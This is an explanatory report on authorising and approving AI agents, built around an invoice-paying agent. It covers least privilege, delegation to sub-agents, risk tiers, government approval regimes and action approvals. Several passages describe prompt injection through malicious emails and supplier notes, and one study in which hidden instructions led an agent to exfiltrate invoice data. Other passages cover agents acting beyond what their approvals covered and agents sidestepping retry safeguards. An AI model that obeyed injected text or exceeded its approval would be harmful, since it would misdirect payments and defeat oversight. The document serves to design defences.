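In October 2026, attackers took over some of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance's own tools and stole about $6.3 billion. According to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), which describes Binance's initial report, the attackers infected an employee's computer through a fake recruitment process. On 20 October they used that computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two other engineers' devices. On one device they found a permission to deploy containers. Nine days later, they used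 stolen credentials to deploy a container and run the script that launched the theft.

The published accounts don't establish which permissions the AI tool held or whose identity it used, so they don't show that it was a confused deputy. They also differ on what the attackers gained through it. The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) reports control of two engineers' wallets, while Khaleej Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer before $6.3-billion attack* (2026) reports control of two developers' systems.

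The role of the deployment permission is clearer, since the attackers used it to launch the theft. UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack* reports that Ori Segal, a security executive who was not involved in the investigation, considers the deployment permissions too broad. Short-lived credentials might not have helped much, because attackers who control an engineer's device can often wait for the next credential. Limiting what any single engineer could deploy, or requiring a second person to approve deployments, would have given the attackers another obstacle.

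### The overlap of three sets

When an agent acts for a user, three sets of rights matter. Let *U* be the user's rights, *A* the rights that the company has approved for the agent, and *T* the rights that the task needs. The agent should hold only the rights that are in all three:

*P = U ∩ A ∩ T*

Suppose the company wants the invoice agent to accept requests from staff. The company would have to approve this first, because under the current record only an arriving invoice can start a run. Suppose too that the clerk can make payments up to £5,000 and asks the agent to pay the £320 stationery invoice.

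| Right | Clerk has it (*U*) | Approved for the agent (*A*) | Task needs it (*T*) | Agent holds it (*P*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the order for this invoice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read other orders | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Pay this supplier £320 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Change the supplier's bank details | Yes | No | No | No |

When numerical limits differ, the lowest one applies. If the clerk's limit is £5,000 and the agent's is £500, the agent can't pay a £700 invoice alone, even at the clerk's request.

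If the clerk asks the agent to change a supplier's bank details, the right is in *U* and *T* but not in *A*, so the system refuses and the clerk has to make the change. If a warehouse assistant who can read orders but not make payments asks the agent to pay an invoice, the right is in *A* and *T* but not in *U*, so the system should refuse this too. If it checked only the agent's rights, the warehouse assistant could spend the company's money through the agent, which would make the agent a confused deputy.

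*U* comes from the company's access system and *A* from the approval record, but *T* is harder to determine because a person or program has to translate a request into rights. If a model does this, a malicious email might cause it to request more rights than the task needs. The formula limits the damage because *P* can never include anything outside *U ∩ A*. For a routine task like paying an invoice, ordinary code can restrict *T* to one order, one supplier and one payment.

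No user is present when the invoice agent works by itself. IMDA's rule of thumb is that people shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have. A sensible way to apply this is to replace *U* with the approver's authority. The finance director can then approve automatic payments of £500 only if the company allows the director to authorise such payments.

### Authority for one pay cycle

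In a case study that IMDA published, the human resources director at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, gives the company's payroll agent new authority each month by issuing a signed credential before the pay cycle. The credential specifies which employee records the agent can use, the rates for mandatory contributions, the rules for expense claims and a ceiling for the total bank transfer, set at the sum of base salaries plus a declared margin.

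Every action then passes through a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the hardware, which checks it against the credential and blocks and logs anything outside the limits. Salaries and bank details stay inside this environment. The agent receives only reference numbers and the reasons a claim needs attention, so a prompt injection can't make it reveal a bank account number.

A ceiling limits the total loss but doesn't make each payment correct. If salaries come to £200,000 and the margin is £10,000, the agent can't send £300,000, but the ceiling alone wouldn't stop it overpaying one employee by £8,000. The other terms in the credential may catch some of these errors. The case study is Terminal 3's own description and gives no error rates, counts of blocked actions or outside test results. Terminal 3 sells privacy technology, so it has an interest in presenting the design well.

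The company could still apply two of these ideas to the invoice agent. The agent doesn't need to see suppliers' bank details, because the payment service can look them up. The company could also replace the agent's access to the supplier register with a tool that returns only whether a supplier is registered.

It could also issue the agent's right to pay one day at a time. At 10:00 each day, after checking the previous day's payments, the clerk would release a credential that expires at 17:00 and has a £10,000 ceiling. A missed check would then stop that day's payments. Under the approval record, the agent loses its approval only after two missed checks in a row, so wrong payments could reach £20,000, twice the accepted risk, before anyone looks.

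### Passing work to another agent

Agents often divide a task and give parts of it to other agents, called sub-agents. The rule for this is *attenuation*, which means that authority passed on may shrink but never grow. If the approved agent has rights *A₀*, its sub-agent *A₁* and that agent's own sub-agent *A₂*, then

*A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ A₂*

Expiry works the same way, since a sub-agent's authority shouldn't outlast that of the agent that granted it. A depth limit controls how many times agents can pass authority on. In Ibrahim and Li's scheme, a limit of 0 forbids passing it on and a limit of 1 allows one further step. Together these rules keep every sub-agent below the authority ceiling, the largest set of effects that the original approval can allow.

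For the invoice agent, the company might approve a sub-agent that only reads emails and has no right to pay. It could access one email for five minutes, with a depth limit of 0, and would return a supplier name, an order number and an amount. IMDA recommends fixed formats like this between agents because free text could carry hidden instructions from one to the next. A malicious email could still make the sub-agent return a false amount, but ordinary code would compare that amount with the purchase order before any payment.

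Some credentials can enforce attenuation. For example, anyone holding a type of token called a macaroon can add restrictions, such as "only this email", that later holders can't remove. Surapani and colleagues caution that these restrictions work only if the receiving system can interpret them. A mailbox server that ignores "only this email" will let the sub-agent read everything.

Attenuation isn't enough when several sub-agents share a limit. If the invoice agent creates two payment sub-agents and gives each a daily limit of £6,000, each has less authority than the original agent, but together they can spend £12,000. In Zhou and Zhang's example of the same problem, a user permits one purchase and an agent tells two others to buy one item each.

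Giving each sub-agent £5,000 of the limit would work, but one could have money left while the other has run out and still has invoices waiting. A shared balance is more flexible, but the sub-agents could overspend if they check it at the same time. If £9,600 has gone out, each may see £400 left and pay £400, which brings the total to £10,400. The payment service therefore has to check the balance and reserve the money in a single step that nothing can interrupt.

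Retries cause a related problem. If the payment service doesn't reply in time, the agent can't tell whether the payment went through, and trying again might pay the supplier twice. Ordinary software attaches the same identifier to both attempts so the service can recognise the duplicate. Zhou and Zhang warn that an agent may instead rethink its plan after a timeout and split the payment or use another tool, so the identifiers no longer match. The invoice agent's identifier should therefore come from ordinary code, which can build it from the supplier and invoice number.

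The company also needs a record of who acted for whom. Without one, the receiving system may receive a valid request from a sub-agent but no information about the person or approval behind it. Each agent that passes on authority should add an entry to a signed chain, listing its own identity, the recipient's identity, the rights granted and when they expire. For the email reader, the chain would lead back through the invoice agent to the approval and its owner.

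### Two proposals for controlling delegation

In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (February 2026), Tomašev and colleagues suggest matching permissions to the stakes. Agents would have standing permissions for routine work that is easy to undo. For high-stakes work, they would get access only when they need it and only for as long as the task lasts, sometimes after a person has approved it. An agent that passes on part of a task would have to limit the sub-agent's permissions to what that part requires. Separate "meta-permissions" would govern which rights an agent may grant to others, since an agent that can do a task competently may be a poor judge of who else can be trusted with it.

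In a long chain, the company may not be able to observe every agent directly. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent monitor the one it delegated to and send a signed report back up the chain. A signature shows who wrote a report but not whether it is accurate, so they suggest that an outside body certify how each agent monitors. They also want automatic "circuit breakers" that cancel credentials along the whole chain when an agent behaves suspiciously.

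The paper proposes these designs but doesn't test them. It leaves open how often a circuit breaker would stop honest work or miss an attack, and how a system would work out the smallest set of rights for a task described in ordinary language. Tomašev and colleagues would give agents with good reputations more freedom, but they acknowledge that an agent could improve its reputation by taking only easy, low-risk tasks. This supports Zhang and Zhang's opposing view that a good record should never raise the limit itself.

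*Overlaying Governance*, from June 2026, is narrower and more precise. Ibrahim and Li store people, agents, resources and delegations as a graph, and a system searches the graph whenever an agent requests access. They prove that, if a company's access rules meet certain conditions, an agent can get access to a resource only when three things are true:

- some person has that access under the company's existing rules;
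- an unbroken chain of valid delegations leads from that person to the agent;
- the agent has an active session in an area of work that covers the resource.

If a delegation expires and no other valid chain exists, the agent loses access. People's own access doesn't change, so a company could add the scheme to its existing rules without rewriting them.

The proof guarantees that some person with the right is at the start of the chain, but not that this person asked for the action. If the clerk and the warehouse assistant both delegate to the same agent, the agent might use the clerk's rights while working for the assistant, because the access check in the paper includes the agent and the resource but not the user. Giving each user a separate agent identity, or adding the user to the check, would prevent this.

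Ibrahim and Li measured speed and memory use on synthetic data modelled on Google Drive and Slack. In the largest test, with 1,000 users and about 786,000 recorded relations, the median check took just under 7 milliseconds. With the agent rules, the average check took up to 2.2 times as long as without them, because some checks were much slower than the rest. Part of the difference may come from the test itself, since only the system with agent rules had to write updates during the run. A delay of this size would hardly matter for paying invoices.

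"Approving AI Agents" illustrates its security with an example but does not test it with real agents and attackers. In the example, a document contains a hidden instruction to push code to production, which an agent with read-only access couldn't obey. This follows from the design if every action passes through the access check. The paper also leaves each company to define what counts as a narrower scope, which is simple for folders inside folders but much harder for a task like "deal with this supplier".

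### NIST's work on agent identity

A tested example would make all of this easier for companies, and NIST is planning one. In February 2026, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The proposed project would apply existing identity standards to agents inside organisations and is intended to produce a practice guide based on commercially available technology. The candidate standards include OAuth, MCP and SPIFFE. The project would initially exclude external agents from untrusted sources, so it may not help much with cases such as a supplier's agent trying to negotiate with the invoice agent.

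Booth and colleagues mostly asked questions in the concept paper. They asked how to establish least privilege when no one can fully predict an agent's actions, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to handle agents that act on someone's behalf. They also asked how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources. Comments on the paper closed on 2 April 2026.

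*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the programme entry for a talk on 10 November, reports that the project has received more than 600 formal responses and been shaped by them. It still describes the demonstration as planned. A company setting up an invoice agent now can use many of the candidate standards, but it has to decide for itself how to combine them and test whether the result enforces what it approved.

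## How risk sets the level of autonomy and who must approve

The payment service can enforce a £500 limit on each payment the invoice agent makes, but someone still has to decide whether that limit is right and whether the finance director is senior enough to approve it. Both decisions depend on what could go wrong, how badly and how often.

### What makes an agent risky

IMDA treats risk as impact, meaning how severe the harm would be, combined with likelihood. Impact depends on how much error the work can tolerate, whether the agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems, how wide a range of actions it can take, and whether anyone can reverse them. Someone can move a meeting that an agent booked for the wrong day, but nobody can take back an email it sent to a customer. Actions that create obligations, such as agreeing to a sale, are also hard to reverse.

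Likelihood depends on how freely the agent chooses its own steps, how complex the task is, how much outside content the agent reads, whether another company provides or runs it, and how complicated the whole system is. Outside systems affect both impact and likelihood, because the agent can leak data to them and attackers can use them to send the agent instructions.

For the invoice agent, the factors look like this:

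| Factor | Invoice agent | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of error | Payments have to be right | Higher impact |
| Sensitive data | Reads the supplier register, but remembers only invoice numbers and payment status | Some impact |
| Reach into outside systems | Can send money out, but not email | Some impact |
| Range of actions | Five tools, of which only one moves money | Lower impact |
| Reversibility | The company may not get a wrong payment back | Higher impact |
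| Autonomy | Follows a set procedure; pays alone up to £500 | Some likelihood |
| Task complexity | Compares a supplier, an order number and an amount | Lower likelihood |
| Outside content | Reads email from anyone | Higher likelihood |
| Outside provider | The company runs the agent, but another company supplies the model | Some likelihood |
| System complexity | One agent, working through invoices in order | Lower likelihood |

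IMDA gives no weights for these factors. The agent reads email from strangers and makes payments that the company may never recover, and the simplicity of the matching task does not offset those risks. An approver who only counted the rows might wrongly call the overall risk moderate.

Autonomy is both a source of risk and the thing the company is trying to decide, so the approver has to propose a level, judge the risk at that level, and, if the risk is too high, change something and judge again. Suppose the first proposal lets the invoice agent pay any matching invoice alone. One false invoice could then cost £40,000. The company could require the clerk's consent to every payment, which lowers autonomy, or cap each payment, which narrows the range of actions. The agent's approval uses some of both measures.

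Sometimes a company should not use an agent. IMDA points out that ordinary software with fixed rules serves some tasks better. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, launched with few security controls, and IMDA advises companies not to deploy it in its current form in systems that handle financial transactions.

### Scales of autonomy

Engineers have sorted automation into levels for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces the practice back to a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. It also cites the levels of driving automation that regulators and carmakers use. For agents, it adopts the five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025), each named after the role left to the user.

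*The Mills Review* (2026), which the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published in July, applies the same five levels to retail finance.

| Level | Person's role | What the agent does | Example from the Mills Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Acts only on command | Summarises a product's terms |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works with the person, who can take over at any point | Compares savings products with the user |
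| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for expertise or preferences | Builds a plan for switching products and asks what the user prefers |
| 4 | Approver | Involves the person only when it fails, reaches a high-risk point or needs consent | Prepares a transfer for approval |
| 5 | Observer | Does everything; the person can read the logs and use an emergency off switch | Carries out approved actions and logs them |

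Feng and colleagues concentrate on design, asking, for example, how to keep users at level 4 from losing interest and giving meaningless approvals. The FCA review focuses more on how the risks change from level to level. When the person is an operator, the main danger is a wrong answer. At levels 2 and 3, people may rely too much on the agent's recommendations or fail to challenge them. At level 4, much depends on how well someone set the permissions and safeguards in advance. At level 5, consent and accountability become harder to establish because no person makes the individual decisions. According to a summary on Mondaq, the review found that the existing rules on senior managers' accountability work well at the first three levels but could work less well at the last two.

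The names of autonomy levels can mislead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales, including one from Morris and colleagues in which the AI is the "consultant" and contributes only when a person calls on it. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant and the agent runs the job. An approval record that gave the autonomy level as "consultant" could therefore describe two very different agents. "Approver" is also confusing, because as a level name it means the person who consents to individual actions. For the invoice agent, that is the clerk. The finance director, who approved the agent itself, may never see a payment. It is safer to write out in the record what the agent may do without asking.

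The invoice agent also has no single level of autonomy, so its approval record sets one for each action. On this scale, the clerk is an observer for payments of up to £500 and an approver for larger ones.

### Why range of action needs its own rating

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* calls for stricter controls at higher levels of autonomy. This is a reasonable default, but autonomy alone is a poor guide to risk. An agent that summarises public news every morning without anyone's involvement is more autonomous than one that proposes changes to suppliers' bank details and waits for a clerk to approve them. But if the clerk carelessly approves one bad change, every later payment for a large supplier could go to a fraudster.

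For this reason, IMDA treats autonomy and range of action separately. The FCA review similarly considers what a system may do, how much it decides for itself and where human approval is required.

Rating them separately also helps the company choose a remedy. If the news agent invents stories, a person could check its summaries, which lowers its autonomy. If the clerk is approving hundreds of bank changes a day, adding a second approver may not help, because that person may also get tired and approve changes without checking them. Taking away the agent's ability to propose the changes would work better.

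### How two companies sort agents and actions

IMDA's framework includes accounts from two companies that turned risk judgements into rules. The companies supplied both accounts themselves.

Dayos, a business automation company, replaced its system for handling internal IT requests with an agent. Before the launch, it scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then used the scores to sort the types of request into three tiers.

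| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status enquiries | Proposes a solution and carries it out once the employee who asked confirms it; no engineer takes part |
| 2 | 30% | Corrections to links between systems, diagnosis of failed connections | Investigates and proposes a fix; an engineer must approve it |
| 3 | 10% | Releases of new software, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

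A reviewer audits a sample of Tier 1 requests every two weeks. Dayos considers this enough because every Tier 1 action is reversible. That makes sense for a status enquiry but is less convincing for an access request, because withdrawing access doesn't undo what someone has already read. The employee who confirms the agent's proposal is also the person who wants the access. If the agent wrongly gives a junior employee access to salary records, the mistake could last two weeks, or longer if the reviewer's sample misses it.

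It is also unclear how Dayos distinguishes an "access request" in Tier 1 from a "permission modification" in Tier 3, since granting access usually means changing a permission. A company copying this scheme should split access requests by how sensitive the resource is. The agent could grant access to a shared calendar without approval, while access to payroll would either need an engineer's approval or be something the agent cannot grant.

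Dayos' third question could also lead a team to let the agent act alone simply because nobody could keep up with reviewing a type of request. It would be safer to narrow what the agent can do until mistakes no longer need a person to catch them. Dayos reports that it retired the old system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees, but it gives no error rates, so readers cannot tell how well the tiers work.

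MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, uses risk to decide how thoroughly to review an agent before allowing it. It sorts agents into five levels of agency, based on factors including their actions and permissions, human oversight and the data they can use. Agents at the lower levels get a light review. Those in the middle need an AI impact assessment, and those at higher levels go to enterprise architecture reviewers, with testing where appropriate.

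MSD doesn't consider monitoring sufficient for the highest levels of autonomy, so it is building software at its AI gateway, which agents' requests pass through, to enforce its policies while agents run. It intends to have this software in place before it enables those levels, even for agents that have passed review. By default, MSD also confines agents that come with outside software to that software, because their vendors may not have tested them across other systems.

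MSD's levels combine autonomy and range of action in one number, which is convenient for sending a proposal to the right reviewers but not enough for approving it. An agent might reach a middle level because it reads sensitive data or because it acts without supervision, and the approver needs to know which.

### Expected loss and rare disasters

When mistakes have a price, a company can support its judgement with some arithmetic:

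*expected loss = number of payments × share that are wrong × average loss per error*

Suppose the company wants the invoice agent to handle more small bills. Its work would double from about 50 invoices a day to 100, or 2,000 payments in a month with 20 working days. If 0.5% of the payments are wrong and each error costs £300 on average, the expected loss is

2,000 × 0.005 × £300 = £3,000 a month.

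Now suppose the company also raises the limits from £500 to £5,000 per payment and from £10,000 to £100,000 a day. If the average error rises to £2,000, the expected loss becomes

2,000 × 0.005 × £2,000 = £20,000 a month.

The agent makes ten errors a month in both cases. Its model, instructions and tools are the same, and it still makes payments on its own within its limits. Only the size of the payments has changed, but the expected loss is nearly seven times higher. If the agent saves £5,000 of staff time a month, it is worth running at the lower limits but not at the higher ones. A fuller comparison would also count the mistakes a clerk would have made doing the same work.

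The error rate needs good evidence. If the company tests the agent on 200 invoices and finds one error, the measured rate is 0.5%, but the 95% confidence interval extends to about 2.75%. At that rate, the expected loss under the lower limits would be £16,500 a month instead of £3,000. If all 200 invoices came from honest suppliers, the test also gives no information about fraud.

Even an accurate average can be misleading. An agent that makes ten £300 errors every month and an agent with a 1% chance each month of losing £300,000 both have an expected loss of £3,000 a month. A company can budget for the first agent's errors, but a single loss by the second could put a small company out of business. Over three years, the second agent has about a 30% chance of causing at least one such loss. Until that happens, its record will look perfect, and someone may well suggest giving it more autonomy.

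Errors can also occur together. A fraudster who finds wording that deceives the agent will use it again, and a fault in reading amounts could affect every invoice from the same supplier. The daily limit matters most in these cases, because it caps the loss before the clerk's next check, however many payments go wrong. Raising the limit would increase the maximum loss from £10,000 to £100,000.

The approver should therefore see the expected loss, to help decide whether the agent is worth having. The approver should also see the largest loss possible before a person next checks, to help decide whether the company could bear it. The invoice agent's approval record gives this largest loss.

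### Who has to agree

Several people each know part of what is needed to judge whether the invoice agent is safe. The finance director can judge whether the possible losses are worth the savings. The security team can work out what a malicious email might achieve. The data owner for the supplier register can decide whether the agent may use it for this purpose. The owner of the payment service knows whether the service can enforce the limits, and the owner of the purchase order system should confirm that the agent can only read orders.

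Each of them should be able to refuse access to what they are responsible for, but their consent covers less than the approver's. The owner of the payment service can agree that the limits work without having a view on whether the company should let an agent pay suppliers. If all five signatures meant the same thing, each person might assume that someone else had considered the whole arrangement. One person, here the finance director, has to accept the remaining risk.

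In another IMDA case study, PwC Singapore divides the work similarly for a system that drafts internal reports. A "use case owner" remains accountable for the system's responsible use and confirms that it serves a real business need. The technology risk team advises on risks and controls, and the developers build and monitor the system. The people who use the drafts must check them.

The approver also needs enough authority. Many companies already have a list of who may commit how much money, and they can use it for agents by comparing each person's limit with the largest loss before the next check. Suppose the financial controller may commit up to £5,000, the finance director up to £50,000, and the board anything above that. The company might then require these approvals:

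| What the agent may do | Largest loss before a person checks | Autonomy | Who must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match invoices and write notes to the clerk | A few hours of staff time | Acts alone | Financial controller |
| Pay up to £500 per payment and £10,000 a day | £10,000 | Acts alone, with a check each morning | Finance director |
| Pay up to £5,000 per payment and £100,000 a day | £100,000 | Acts alone, with a check each morning | Board |
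| Change suppliers' bank details | No clear limit | Not allowed | Nobody may approve it |

When one approval covers several actions, the riskiest action should determine who signs. Otherwise, a team could describe its agent as a tool for matching invoices and get the financial controller's signature for an agent that also pays invoices.

Financial loss isn't a good measure of risk for every agent. A recruitment agent that unfairly rejects applicants may cost the company nothing for months. Governments have dealt with harms like this for longer, and two of their systems for approving software are useful models.

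### The US authorization to operate

An authorising official accepts a system's risk for a US federal agency, following the process in NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-37, Revision 2, 2018). The official's decision to let a system run is called an *authorization to operate*.

Staff first prepare a package for the official containing the security and privacy plans, the results of testing the controls, and a plan for dealing with the weaknesses that remain. The official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and can attach conditions. The official's representative can do much of the work, but can't accept the risk or sign the decision. If a system matters to several parts of government, their officials can authorise it jointly and share the responsibility.

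An authorization normally has an end date. If an agency monitors a system well enough, it can replace the fixed date with "ongoing authorization", in which the official regularly reviews new evidence and decides whether the risk is still acceptable. Certain events can also trigger a new review or a full reauthorization:

- new information about threats, vulnerabilities or the harm they could cause;
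- a growing number of weaknesses found through monitoring;
- new business or mission requirements;
- a change of authorising official;
- a significant change in the results of the risk assessment;
- a significant change to the system, the controls it shares with other systems or its surroundings;
- the crossing of a threshold that the organisation set in advance.

A change of official is easy to overlook because the system stays the same, but the new official has not yet accepted the risk. Under NIST's process, the new official reads the existing package and the latest monitoring results, then either signs to accept the risk or asks for a reauthorization. If David Mercer left the invoice company, the next finance director should do the same. Otherwise, the approval record would name someone who can no longer withdraw the approval.

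NIST wrote this revision for information systems in general, before companies began using agents built on language models. It has no scale of autonomy, so a company would need to add one.

### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal government sets the level of human involvement and the seniority of the approver according to the likely harm. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that make or support decisions affecting people's legal rights, privileges or interests. The version in force in April 2024 had four impact levels.

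| Level | Impact | Typical effects | Who may decide | Outside expert review | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief | The system alone | None | None |
| II | Moderate | Likely reversible and short-term | The system alone | At least one expert | None |
| III | High | Hard to reverse and ongoing | A person makes the final decision | At least one expert | Deputy head |
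| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | A person makes the final decision | At least two experts | Treasury Board |

A deputy head is the most senior official in a department, and the Treasury Board is a committee of ministers. A system that could do permanent harm therefore needs approval from outside the department that wants to use it. This safeguard is sensible because the department gets most of the benefit.

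Someone is still responsible for a system marked "None" in the last column. An assistant deputy minister, or another person named by the deputy head, must complete an impact assessment and publish the results before the system goes live. The assessment is a scored questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which records the name of the assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme. A department that significantly modifies a system must complete a new assessment, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The new score may bring further requirements.

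The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat plans to review the directive every two years, so departments need to check the current requirements. *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* describes a staff proposal that the responsible assistant deputy minister approve a summary of how each system is fair, effective and transparent, and submit it before the system goes live. This would bring low-impact systems closer to having formal sign-off.

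The American approach requires a named official to accept the risk of even a minor system, which takes time but makes clear who decided. Canada's 2024 version reserved formal approval for serious cases. A company can combine the two by naming an approver for every agent that acts on its behalf and requiring a more senior one as the possible harm grows. For a low-risk agent, the approver might be a team leader who spends ten minutes on a short form.

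### How much autonomy firms grant

The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that the FCA expects regulated firms to show that they understand how autonomous their AI agents are, what risks that autonomy creates and which controls they need.

The best recent figures for UK finance come from a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, which they published on 26 October 2026 as *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full survey, which included the detailed questions on agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the results for these 105 firms:

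| How firms use agents | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| To support people's decisions | 80% |
| To carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| With conditional autonomy, where some actions need a person's approval | 22% |
| With broad autonomy and little human involvement at the time | 2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a firm can have several kinds of agent. Each share is a percentage of firms, so a bank with one rule-based agent counts as much as a bank with a hundred.

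Firms are especially cautious about letting agents handle money. No more than 9% were using agents, or planning to within a year, for sensitive actions such as initiating payments, executing trades or approving outcomes for customers. By comparison, 16% already used them to communicate with customers automatically, and 34% either did or planned to. The invoice agent would therefore be unusual among these firms, even though it has narrow limits and follows a fixed procedure.

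These results come from only 105 firms. Two per cent is about two firms, so one more or one fewer would change the figure noticeably. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) says that the findings describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector, and that comparisons with the 2024 survey need care because the respondents and questions have changed. Financial firms also face closer regulation than most companies, so other companies may be less cautious.

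Another survey seems to contradict this one. According to CIO Dive, the Cloud Security Alliance found in June that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy. The gap between 93% and 2% is probably due largely to different definitions of autonomy. An agent that pays small invoices under fixed rules is autonomous in the sense that nobody approves each payment, but it doesn't have broad autonomy. It would be more useful to ask firms what their agents can do without consent, and up to what amount.

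The UK survey also found that firms put more effort into checks before deployment than afterwards. The law firm Lewis Silkin notes in *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) that human approval and reviews before deployment were common, while monitoring and periodic reviews were much less common. DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms had company-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring. This matters for any approval that relies on later checks, such as the invoice agent's approval, which relies on the clerk's checks each morning.

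## Approving single actions while the agent runs

The clerk's morning check comes after the invoice agent has paid, but for invoices above £500, the agent prepares the payment and waits for the clerk's consent. This is an action approval, and it lets someone use facts that nobody had when the company approved the agent. On 1 December, the finance director could only judge routine invoices in general, while the clerk can look at a particular supplier's invoice on the day it arrives.

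The clerk's consent can't replace the standing approval, because the clerk decides only whether to make one payment. Zhou and Zhang define an approval as a confirmation that either permits a sensitive operation or expands the authority an agent already has. Letting the clerk expand that authority would be risky, so clicking "approve" shouldn't let the agent do more than its approval record allows. For example, the system should stop the agent from changing a supplier's bank details even if the clerk says yes.

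### One request from start to finish

Suppose a registered supplier emails a £740 invoice for office chairs. The order number is right and £740 is still due. Because the amount is over £500, the payment service holds the payment and sends the clerk an approval request. The payment service has to do this rather than the model, because a malicious email could cause the model to skip this step.

Triggers for approval can include more than the amount. IMDA recommends requiring consent for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, and letting users add their own triggers. For example, if a supplier that normally bills once a month sends six £400 invoices in one morning, that is a good reason to ask the clerk, even though each invoice is below the limit.

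IMDA advises keeping requests short and making the risk clear, instead of giving people long logs. The request for the chairs might list the supplier, the amount and the order, and mention that finance staff changed the supplier's bank details three days ago. That last fact is the most likely to reveal a fraud. Ordinary code should fill in the request from the company's records, since an agent misled by a fraudster may describe a false invoice as routine.

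In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much the contents of a request matter. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the individual invoice lines into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows where the file's contents came from.

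Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four layouts.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
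| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The gap between the last two layouts may be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best layout, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

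When the clerk clicks "approve", the consent should cover one payment of £740, to one account, for one invoice. If any of these changes, the agent needs to ask again. Software often fails to enforce this. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about approval faults that the makers of three agent products have since fixed. In 12, the product did something that the approval had never covered, for example because the dialog hid part of a command. In the other five, something changed after the approval, such as the contents of an approved script before it ran. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they don't show how common the problem is in other products.

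If the clerk doesn't answer, the payment should wait. IMDA recommends refusing by default when human supervisors are unreachable. A delay may annoy the supplier, but the company can still pay later, whereas it may never recover a wrong payment. The request should also expire, perhaps after two working days, so that a clerk back from holiday doesn't approve payments based on old information.

### How long consent lasts

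Many agents let people consent to more than one action at a time. An IMDA case study describes CodeBuddy, a coding agent that engineers at the Chinese technology company Tencent use. Its default rules depend on the action:

| Action | Default rule |
|---|---|
| Read files | No consent needed |
| Edit files | Consent lasts for the session |
| Run a shell command | Consent is permanent for the project or the command |
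| Make a web request | Consent needed |
| Call an outside tool through MCP | "Allow", "ask" or "deny" rules, plus a trust check on each newly connected server |

Consent to edit files ends with the session, so the developer has to decide again next time. A developer who permanently allows a shell command, however, approves every later run, including runs in circumstances nobody has considered. In effect, this is a standing approval without an expiry date, a named owner or a judgement of risk, and the developer may not have the authority to give it.

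CodeBuddy has a partial safeguard. Suppose a developer has permanently allowed a command that fetches documentation, and the agent later proposes a similar command that also writes an unexpected file. CodeBuddy can then ask for approval again, but only if its monitoring flags the new command as suspicious.

Long-lasting consents are common. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had written a rule as of June 2026 that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python program, which is almost the same as allowing everything. A company should list such rules with its other standing approvals and give them expiry dates. For the invoice agent, a button marked "always allow this supplier" would let the clerk remove the £500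 limit without the finance director knowing, so the payment service shouldn't offer one.

### How carefully people review

People who see many similar prompts tend to stop reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. They also tend to trust a system that has usually been right, which is known as automation bias. Both make action approvals less useful than they seem.

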